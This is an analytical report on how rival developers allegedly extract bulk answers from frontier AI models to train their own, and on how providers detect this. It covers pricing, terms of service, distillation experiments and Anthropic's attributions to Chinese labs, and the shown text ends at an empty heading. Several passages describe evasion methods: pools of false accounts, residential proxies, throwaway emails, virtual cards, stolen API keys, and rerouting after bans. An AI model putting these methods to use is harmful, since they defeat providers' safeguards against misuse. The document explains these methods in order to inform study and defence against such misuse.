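# How rival developers are alleged to obtain bulk access to frontier AI models, and how providers detect and limit it

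## What bulk access to a model is and why it is restricted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies build such models, keep them on servers that they or their partners control, and sell access over the internet. Customers send text and get text back, but never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Most customers use the answers directly, for example to fix a program or summarise a contract. A company that builds AI models may also want them as training material, because a weaker model can improve by training on a stronger model's answers, but this requires answers in bulk.

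Providers allow such collection in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Since January 2025, American providers have accused Chinese developers of doing it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for example, alleges that three Chinese laboratories drew more than 16 million answers from Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. Most of the evidence for these accusations comes from the companies making them.

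### How customers reach a model

The simplest route is a consumer subscription. A person signs up on a website or in an app, pays a flat monthly price and types questions. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan* lists Pro at $20 a month in the United States. Max, which has a larger allowance, costs $100.

Software developers mostly use the API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends requests to the model. The provider charges by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word, and charges more for output than for input. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the company's strongest models. Providers count alleged copying in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer. At those prices, an exchange with a 1,000-token request and a 2,000-token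 answer costs just under nine cents, and a million such exchanges cost $88,000.

Twenty dollars buys half a million tokens of Fable 5.2's output through the API, which charges by the token. A subscriber who paid a flat $20 a month and used more than that would pay less per token than an API customer. This gives anyone who wants answers in bulk a reason to run software through subscriptions meant for individuals.

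The third route is a cloud platform. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft all offer other companies' models to their business customers. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, a request for Claude through Amazon's service goes to Amazon, which promises its customers not to pass their inputs or the model's outputs to the model's developer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, may then see little or none of the traffic. The arrangement differs between platforms, though, and Anthropic now manages or hosts some of the cloud versions itself.

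Aggregators, also known as routers, openly offer many companies' models through one interface, so an application developer can switch between models without opening an account with each provider. The aggregator may send requests under its own credentials, and the provider then sees the aggregator but not the customer. A reseller, by contrast, sells access to a provider's model without permission. In the Chinese market, such a business is called a "transfer station".

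### Accounts, limits and records

An account is the registration a provider uses to identify a customer, usually tied to an email address and a means of payment. On an API, accounts belong to an organisation, and the provider sets limits for the organisation as a whole. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes two kinds of limit. A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an organisation may use per minute, and a spend limit caps its monthly bill.

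The monthly spending cap restricts a bulk collector more than the speed limit does. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, an organisation can draw 100,000 output tokens a minute from Fable 5.2 and spend $500 a month. At the nine cents per exchange given above, $500 pays for about 5,700 exchanges, and a program running at full speed would use up the money in less than two hours. On the highest standard tier, the limits are 800,000 output tokens a minute and $200,000 a month. That pays for about 2.3 million exchanges, and the program would reach the cap in four days. New organisations may start with even lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its protection against fraud.

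A customer who wants millions of exchanges can therefore build up a history of ordinary use, or negotiate a custom arrangement with Anthropic's staff, who will presumably want to know who the customer is. The other option is to divide the work among many organisations. An account pool is a set of accounts run by one operator, who spreads traffic across them and replaces any that the provider bans. Anthropic calls this a "hydra cluster".

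Detection also depends on what data a provider keeps. By default, Anthropic stores prompts to its Fable models and their answers for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep the content of their requests and so cannot search it later. These customers usually have good reasons for the arrangement, such as confidential client files.

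### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The more advanced model is usually called the teacher and the less advanced one the student, terms Helen Toner (2026) used in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

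The developer chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty code, and assembles a large set of prompts that call for it. Its software sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the answer. The developer then removes duplicates, answers that were cut off, and answers that fail a check, such as code that does not run. This leaves a collection of prompts, each with a good answer.

The student then trains on these pairs, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For each pair, the training program computes the probability the student assigns to each successive token of the teacher's answer, then adjusts the student's weights to raise those probabilities. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the sum over t of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the student's probability. After enough pairs, the student gives answers similar to the teacher's on prompts outside the collection.

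Imitation is the oldest use of bulk answers, but a developer can also use the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Some tasks, such as sums, are easy to score. CNAS contrasts these with moving a whole codebase into another programming language while keeping every feature intact, where the grader has to be very capable. A developer that lacks such a grader can send its student's attempts to the teacher with a marking scheme and train on the scores. Each answer may be a single number, so these requests would look quite different in a provider's logs from requests for long worked examples.

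Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of new problems, which a capable model can write. Anthropic says that some of the traffic it attributes to rival laboratories was aimed at generating such problems and produced tens of thousands of distinct tasks. CNAS also lists data cleaning, in which a developer uses the stronger model to remove errors and poor material from its existing training data.

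Reasoning traces are especially valuable for imitation. Many current models write out their working before they answer, including approaches they try, check and sometimes abandon. The final answer to a hard mathematics problem may be one line long, and a model trained only on that line gets the result without the steps shown in the trace. According to CNAS, many American developers hide their models' traces so that rivals cannot train on them, and customers now mostly see a summary or nothing. Ordinary customers therefore lose one way of checking how the model reached its answer.

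Toner told the senators that distillation can only be one part of a longer training process, letting a developer shorten or skip some stages, and that stealing the whole teacher model would require taking its weights. The student model's developer still needs a base model, chips and engineers. CNAS instead stresses that American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, and that distillation bypasses those defences because it needs only the model's answers, which are for sale.

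### What providers forbid

The three large American providers all restrict training on outputs, though their wording differs. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not "use outputs to train an AI model" without the company's prior authorisation. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an outside summary. As written, the rule covers any model, including a small one that does not compete with other models. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who use the company's fine-tuning services to adapt a model for their own use.

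OpenAI's rule is narrower. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, bar customers from using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also bar automated extraction of outputs and bypassing rate limits, so a subscriber who collects answers with software breaks the terms even if they don't intend to build a competing model. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, which covers businesses and API customers, includes an exception. It allows them to train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they keep those models to themselves, and to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (April 2025) likewise barred customers from using the service to develop competing models.

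OpenAI's customers nevertheless own the answers they receive, because both sets of terms assign the output to them. The company objects to one use of those answers, on the basis of the contract. Toner likewise described the alleged Chinese campaigns as breaches of the providers' terms of service. She thought distillation might also count as improper acquisition of trade secrets where it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

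The rules on resale support the rules on training. Anthropic forbids customers to resell or proxy Claude "through unauthorized means", and names services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Some resellers are authorised, so resale breaks the rules only when it lacks permission. Anthropic also forbids using several accounts to avoid detection and opening a new account after a ban. OpenAI bars business customers from reselling or leasing their accounts, and from trading in API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software.

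Providers also restrict access by country. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries in other countries until September 2025, when Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. OpenAI and Google each limit use to countries on their own lists.

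Anthropic justified the ownership rule by arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. It mentioned distillation as a further danger. It later argued against distillation on commercial grounds, that rivals obtain expensive capabilities cheaply, and on safety grounds, that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The safety argument is plausible, since there is no particular reason that training a model on coding answers would teach it to refuse requests about weapons. But Anthropic reported no test of a distilled model to support this argument.

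Under the regional rules, a developer in Beijing breaks Anthropic's terms by using Claude at all, whether to draft emails or to train a rival model. Many people in China buy access from resellers for everyday coding or translation. Proof that traffic came from China through a false account therefore shows a breach of the terms, but not what the traffic was for.

### Authorised and disputed distillation

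Much distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner noted, and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs has done the same with its own premium model. Some providers sell distillation as a service. CNAS mentions OpenAI's tools for business customers who want a custom model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. Academic researchers often distil from commercial models, and Toner said the field largely accepts this so long as they are not building a commercial competitor. That acceptance is an informal custom, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule as broad as Anthropic's.

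Unauthorised distillation is distillation from a provider's model in breach of the provider's terms. Providers also use the terms "illicit distillation", "adversarial distillation" and "distillation attacks", which do not always mean the same thing. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, carried out on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that trained a rival chatbot on ChatGPT's answers would break OpenAI's terms but would not meet that definition.

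The technique is the same whether or not the provider permits it. A single prompt for a carefully reasoned data analysis could come from a bank, a doctoral student or a competitor, and the provider may not be able to tell which from the wording. It has to consider who the customer is and look for patterns across many requests. Rules that are too strict will block legitimate customers, and the share of legitimate customers that a detector wrongly flags is its false positive rate. One remedy is identity verification, which requires customers to prove who they are before or during use but makes the product harder to buy.

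### History to January 2025

The name "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked on image and speech recognition and wanted to compress large models into small ones that would be cheaper to run. An image classifier given a picture of a dog assigns a probability to every possible label, and even the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information, since "wolf" scores higher than "car". Hinton and his colleagues trained the small model to match all of these probabilities. Frontier APIs generally return text without the full set of probabilities, so distillation through an API relies mostly on the text.

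*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that a paying customer could copy a model through its interface. The targets included machine-learning services from Amazon and the start-up BigML, and the models were far simpler than today's. For a logistic regression, which weighs d features of an input and returns a probability, each answer gives one linear equation in the model's d + 1 unknown numbers, so a customer can solve for all of them with d + 1 well-chosen queries. Returning only the label, without the probabilities, made copying harder but did not prevent it. Nobody can solve for a frontier model's weights this way, but the idea that selling a model's answers can give away some of the model still applies.

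The dispute became widely known after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model with downloadable weights, and its results came close to those of OpenAI's best public model. Within days David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said on television that there was substantial evidence of distillation from OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek, but declined to give details. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

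## How many answers a copying developer needs: training experiments

How much a rival can gain from another company's model depends partly on how many answers a student model needs before it improves. Researchers can measure this without seeing anyone's secret training runs. They test a student, train it on a known number of a teacher model's answers, and test it again. The experiments below mostly use students with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, which are far smaller than frontier models but cheap enough to train many times.

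### Two results from early 2025

In the paper that introduced R1, DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems with R1's working. One of these models, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then solved 72.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The same starting model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, without R1's answers. DeepSeek owned R1, so this distillation was authorised.

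Within weeks, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) reported in *s1* a large improvement from far less data. They gathered 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, then picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after training on those 1,000 examples. It solved 16 after training on all 59,000, and 11 after training on 1,000 picked at random. With only 30 problems, the difference between 15 and 16 means little. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model had already learned a good deal of reasoning from its original training data, so a few examples were enough to bring it out.

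### Agent tasks in 2026

More recent experiments have tested agents, which carry out a task over many steps, such as clicking on web pages or editing files. The record of one attempt is called a trajectory. Each step usually takes one request and one answer, so a single trajectory can appear in a provider's logs as dozens of exchanges.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed commercial model, as the teacher. Gemini explored six practice websites, including a forum and an online shop, and wrote 3,000 tasks for them. It then attempted each task and judged whether it had succeeded. This produced 2,322 successful attempts, with 16,353 steps in total. After training on them, a 9-billion-weight Qwen student improved from 31.0% to 41.5% on 381 test tasks written by people. Gemini scored 51.2%, so the student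 closed about half the gap.

Much of the gain came early. The student reached 37.0% with 715 trajectories and 40.2% with 1,430, and the last 892 added only 1.3 points. The student also improved on software that was not in its training data. Its score on simple tasks in an enterprise platform rose from 33.3% to 51.5%.

Coding agents show a similar curve at larger sizes. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where the agent's fix must pass the project's own tests. Before this training, the model solved 24.4%. Training on 4,200 trajectories raised that to 41.0%, a gain of 16.6 points. With about 25,000 trajectories from a stronger GLM model, it solved 49.5%, so roughly 21,000 more trajectories and a better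 teacher added only another 8.5 points.

*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) tested larger training sets on a student model with 14 billion weights. Increasing the data 37-fold, from 4,000 to 150,000 samples, raised the student's score by only seven points, from 42.1% to 49.1%, although the score was still rising at the end.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the number of answers. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 task sources while keeping the dataset at 10,000 trajectories. The resulting students scored from 0% to 32% on 100 SWE-bench problems. For their final model, they trained a 32-billion-weight student on 100,000 trajectories, which raised its average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%.

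The student stopped improving when the researchers grew the dataset from about 32,000 to 100,000 trajectories by having the teacher repeat the same tasks. It improved again after they had a model rewrite some of the tasks into thousands of new versions. A developer that wants to use millions of answers therefore needs a large supply of varied prompts, which is harder to get than more attempts at old ones.

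### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

All of these students learned from reasoning as well as final answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much the reasoning matters. They trained students on different parts of R1's output on 10,000 problems. Because R1 shows its full reasoning, they could compare the full traces with what a customer would get from a provider that hides them. The table gives the percentage of questions each student answered correctly on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics questions. The last column gives results on a coding test.

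| Training material | Qwen (7 billion), JEEBench | Llama (8 billion), JEEBench | Qwen, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 |
| Answers only | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| Full traces and answers | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 |

Training on ten thousand answers without reasoning made the Qwen student worse, and adding reasoning summaries only partly reversed the decline. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, which shows customers only summaries, the same student's JEEBench score fell to 1.6% after training on summaries and answers. But even training on full reasoning traces made the Llama student slightly worse at coding.

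Reasoning also mattered in the agent experiments. When Shen and colleagues removed it from their 4,200 trajectories and kept only the actions, the student scored 23.0%, slightly below the untrained model. Lù and Reddy's student lost 7.9 of its 10.5 points when they removed the reasoning. The number of exchanges a developer collects therefore means little unless we also know whether they include the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder, but Zhang and colleagues found that a developer can recover part of the benefit without it.

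Missing reasoning may also help explain why a stronger model can be a worse teacher. Raoof and colleagues had five models each produce 10,000 trajectories for the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the benchmarks but the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9% on three tests, against 18.2% for the student of GLM-4.7, an older open model. Shen and colleagues likewise found GLM-4.5-Air a much better teacher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two performed similarly on SWE-bench. They attributed the difference partly to GLM's longer and more detailed traces. Raoof and colleagues did not test whether this explains Codex's result. If it does, their experiment understates what a developer could gain from Codex's full reasoning, the kind of material the alleged campaigns often sought.

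### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic has also run distillation experiments. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports in one sentence that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in agent tasks, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The company did not describe the method, give the number of exchanges, name the student model or publish that model's scores before and after training.

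The claim is hard to use without a number, because the campaigns in the same report range from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, and "fewer" could mean ten thousand or a hundred million. The public experiments make the claim easy to believe, at least for small student models. Lù and Reddy's training set held 16,353 exchanges, about 4% of the smallest campaign, though they needed further requests to Gemini to write the tasks, make the failed attempts and judge the results.

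Anthropic also reports that distilling from a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous capabilities, including in biology and hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It argues that general reasoning supports performance in nearly every field. Lù and Reddy's student model showed a similar but harmless effect when it trained on forums and shops and then did better on unfamiliar office software. But those tasks have much more in common than ordinary coding and virology do, since they all involve filling in forms on websites.

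To support the stronger claim, Anthropic would have to show how well the student model performed dangerous tasks before and after training on Claude's answers. It would also have to compare that student with one trained on the same amount of material from an open model. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the danger comes from Claude's answers in particular or would come from any good reasoning data, much of which anyone can download.

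### How much distillation explains

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation explains rather little of Chinese progress. He examined Anthropic's first accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He judged the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek too few to matter for its next model. For the other two accused companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. He thought that amount could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, but he still would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in what these companies can do.

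Lambert's main reason is reinforcement learning, where producing the student model's own attempts takes most of the computing power, and a developer cannot buy those attempts from another company's model. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he put typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts and described them as the start of a long process. He concluded that distillation was "becoming less impactful" as reinforcement learning grew.

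*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes much the same argument. Zyphra also distils, mainly because a model's answers cost far less than those of human experts, but the developer credits reinforcement learning with the big jumps in ability. Published recipes are consistent with this. Interconnects lists the stages for Zhipu's GLM-5 as one round of supervised fine-tuning followed by three of reinforcement learning, though the list does not show how much each stage contributed.

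CNAS takes the opposite view. It argues that better fine-tuning improves the reinforcement learning that follows, because a student model that can already solve more of the problems learns from harder ones. It adds that the accused companies are competent and work in a highly competitive market, so they would be unlikely to go to such trouble without some benefit. China's industry for expert-written training data is also fairly undeveloped, which suggests that developers get such material elsewhere.

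CNAS admits that outsiders can't directly measure how much a Chinese company's model gains from distillation. Doing so would require training the model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

One experiment by Raoof and colleagues comes close to testing this disagreement on a small scale. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 2.7% on three agent benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score only to 3.6%, because a model that almost never succeeds has very little to learn from. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 distilled trajectories instead raised the score to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 21.7%. On the wider set of seven benchmarks, the model trained with both methods scored 27.9%, slightly higher than a model fine-tuned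 on 100,000 trajectories without reinforcement learning.

So CNAS is right that starting with distillation can make later training far more productive, and Lambert is right that this first step can be small and that a developer with good reinforcement learning needs fewer answers. But the teacher was GLM-4.7, which anyone can download, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Chinese developer needs an American model for distillation. Zhipu, which makes GLM, is one of the companies Anthropic accuses, but the campaign Anthropic describes took place in June and July 2026, months after GLM-4.7 came out.

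Some arguments on each side are weaker than they look. CNAS says the tokens allegedly taken, even divided among three companies, exceed R1's whole fine-tuning set by "orders of magnitude", and cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for that set. Splitting Lambert's range equally gives each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as much. But the split was not equal, and at Lambert's rate DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens. Returns also fall as datasets grow, so twenty times the tokens would bring far less than twenty times the benefit.

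The companies' behaviour shows that they find the answers useful, but not that they depend on them. Interconnects suggests another motive, which is that Chinese developers are short of chips and buying answers lets them use someone else's. American developers do it too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, from May 2026, reports that Elon Musk, when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly."

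Lambert was probably too quick to dismiss 150,000 exchanges. A few thousand trajectories, which might amount to that many exchanges, made a large difference to Shen and colleagues' student model. DeepSeek's models start from a much higher level and would presumably gain less, but a well-chosen set could still help in a field where those models are weak. Lambert allows for this, citing a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Anthropic also said that some of DeepSeek's traffic used Claude as a grader, and none of these experiments measures what a frontier grader adds to reinforcement learning.

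On this evidence, distillation is a cheap way to start teaching a model a new skill, but it contributes a smaller share of the finished model as the developer does more training of its own. It is unknown how much American models in particular have contributed to any Chinese model.

### What this means for limits on volume

The smaller a useful dataset is, the less a provider achieves by capping how much each customer can buy. At nine cents an exchange with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, a dataset the size of Lù and Reddy's would cost about $1,470. One organisation on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, which has a spending limit of $500 a month, could buy it in three months, and three organisations could buy it in one. R1's traces in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged about 6,100 tokens, and 10,000 answers of that length from Fable 5.2 would cost around $2,450. Five organisations on the lowest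 tier could collect them in a month without exceeding their limits.

A spending cap is more effective against large collections. Generating the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set would cost $256,000 at Fable's output price. Together, 500 organisations on the lowest tier could not spend that much in a month, though a single organisation on the highest standard tier could spend it in about six weeks. Collecting answers to a million prompts, Lambert's figure, would cost a similar amount, or more for agent tasks with many steps.

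A developer also has to collect more answers than the final dataset contains, because finding out which ones help takes many attempts. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 task sources at 10,000 trajectories each, using 950,000 trajectories before they settled on a recipe. A cap on answers makes that search harder. But a developer can do most of the searching with an open model, as Raoof and colleagues did, and use the closed one only for the last few thousand answers. That volume looks much like a small software company's ordinary use.

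## Networks of false accounts in providers' records

A developer that wants millions of answers needs many accounts at once, though one small account can supply a few thousand. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have found thousands of coordinated false accounts, and they attribute much of the traffic to Chinese AI developers. Google has described a large extraction attempt without saying who was behind it.

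### What makes an account false

When a customer signs up, the provider learns their name, email address, internet connection and payment method. The operator of a false account replaces some or all of these. The name may belong to an invented person or to a firm that does no real business, and the email address may come from a throwaway email service.

The connection matters under the regional rules because every request arrives from a network (IP) address, which usually reveals the country and often whether the connection belongs to a home, an office or a data centre. A user in China can send traffic through a relay in a country that the provider serves. Some relays, called residential proxies, use household connections, so the requests look like those of home users. The operator may pay with a stolen card or a virtual one, a card number for online purchases that the holder can cancel and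 replace.

Most of these things have innocent uses. Careful shoppers pay with virtual cards, and people who dislike advertising sign up with throwaway email addresses, so a provider has to look for combinations of them. Anthropic described one account whose operator created it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and routed its traffic through American servers that hid its origin. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was using Claude to write a grant application for research on pox viruses.

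Someone with a stolen API key does not need to create a false account. The provider sees a real company's account, with its payment history and usage limits, and bills that company. Programmers sometimes leave keys in published code or inside apps, where thieves look for them. Anthropic reported that one French-speaking criminal had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for such secrets. Criminals in the same loose group also stole AI keys during break-ins at software companies and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

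Those thieves were extortionists, not AI developers. Anthropic says the resellers who supply Chinese laboratories also use stolen keys, but it has not said how many, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the alleged extraction was billed to other customers.

### How an account pool survives bans

In an account pool, software sends each of the user's requests through whichever account is available. When the provider bans an account, the software sends the next request through another, and the user may notice nothing. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

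Software can also open the new accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes two hacking groups linked to China, neither of them an AI developer. One tried a program that opens paid accounts automatically and cancels them straight afterwards. The other pooled accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and shared the cost, using free trials to cover part of it.

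A pool of accounts is harder to shut down when it uses several kinds of access. Anthropic says the networks it found spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so that no single ban could stop them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that American security agencies have described software that automatically changes routes after a block.

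Bans still hinder the operator. A replacement account needs a new identity and may start with low limits, and the operator may lose money already paid into the old one. But a determined operator can recover quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

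### Anthropic's February 2026 cases

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not say when any of the campaigns began or ended. It gave only a combined total for the accounts, about 24,000, though it said Moonshot had used "hundreds".

DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods, which Anthropic took as a sign that software was dividing the work among them. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. Others asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks these were probably used to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored subjects. These requests are better evidence of purpose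 than the volume of traffic, because few customers would want such rewrites in bulk, though a Chinese content-moderation firm might.

Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. The company first sought answers on coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

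Anthropic also described a single network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. It did not name the operator or say whether these accounts were among the 24,000. If most of them were, the 24,000 figure would mostly reflect the size of one reseller's business. A laboratory that buys access from a reseller may send a few requests through each of thousands of accounts it did not open.

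### Alibaba and Zhipu

Anthropic's largest accusation first became public through a letter to two senators dated 10 June 2026. Anthropic told them that people affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 false accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic declined to discuss specifics and Alibaba had no comment, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of "Illicitly" Accessing AI Models*.

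*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

In September, Anthropic raised its count of Alibaba's exchanges to more than 151 million, made between May and July. The campaign targeted the reasoning of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, mainly on software engineering and long tasks for agents. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models.

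The accounts came from two main pools. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, throwaway email addresses and virtual cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, which suggests that an outside reseller ran at least part of the system and had several laboratories as customers. Anthropic did not explain how it distinguished Alibaba's traffic from the rest.

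It also did not say how much money it received. At the nine cents calculated earlier for a short exchange with Fable 5.2, 151 million exchanges would cost more than $13 million. The real figure could be very different because Alibaba used other models and outsiders don't know how long the exchanges were. The purchase was large either way, and some of the money may have come from stolen cards.

Zhipu's campaign was smaller and used far fewer accounts. According to Anthropic, the company rotated through 273 accounts over ten days in June to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, then sent the captured traces back to Claude to clean them up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning program. It also attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and said most were for cleaning, which is hard to reconcile with the lower count. Zhipu also had Claude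 score training data and write new tasks with solutions and tests.

A captured trace that goes back to Claude several times for cleaning adds several exchanges to the total but only one example to the training set. Three million such exchanges could therefore produce a much smaller dataset than three million first-time answers.

### Why the totals do not measure growth

The table gives Anthropic's minimum totals, with daily averages worked out from the periods it named.

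| Company | Published in 2026 | Period counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | 13 million | Unknown |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
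| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The February and September figures for DeepSeek's traffic are hard to compare, although the second is eighty times the first. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what period the February figure covers, and the September figure comes from two weeks that may have been unusually busy. The later campaigns of DeepSeek and Moonshot also included requests that the companies had allegedly forwarded to Claude from their own customers, which Anthropic's February description of DeepSeek did not mention.

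Earlier in 2026, Anthropic also strengthened its classifiers, the programs that sort suspicious requests from ordinary ones. It now tries to trace a whole network to one organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. Both changes would raise the totals even if the traffic stayed the same.

The two Alibaba figures show the difficulty, because their periods overlap. If the June count was complete, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place by 5 June, and Alibaba must have made at least 122 million in the remaining eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. This is possible, since the peak was nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may instead have gone back over its logs and found exchanges from May that it had missed. It has not said which explanation is right.

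Heavy traffic from false accounts can also serve purposes other than distillation. Anthropic also described a Chinese app studio that ran fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, using throwaway accounts and Chinese resellers, to get lonely Americans to pay for more messages. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the studio in two weeks of April 2026, or roughly 170,000 a day, which is close to Zhipu's average.

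### Google's and OpenAI's cases

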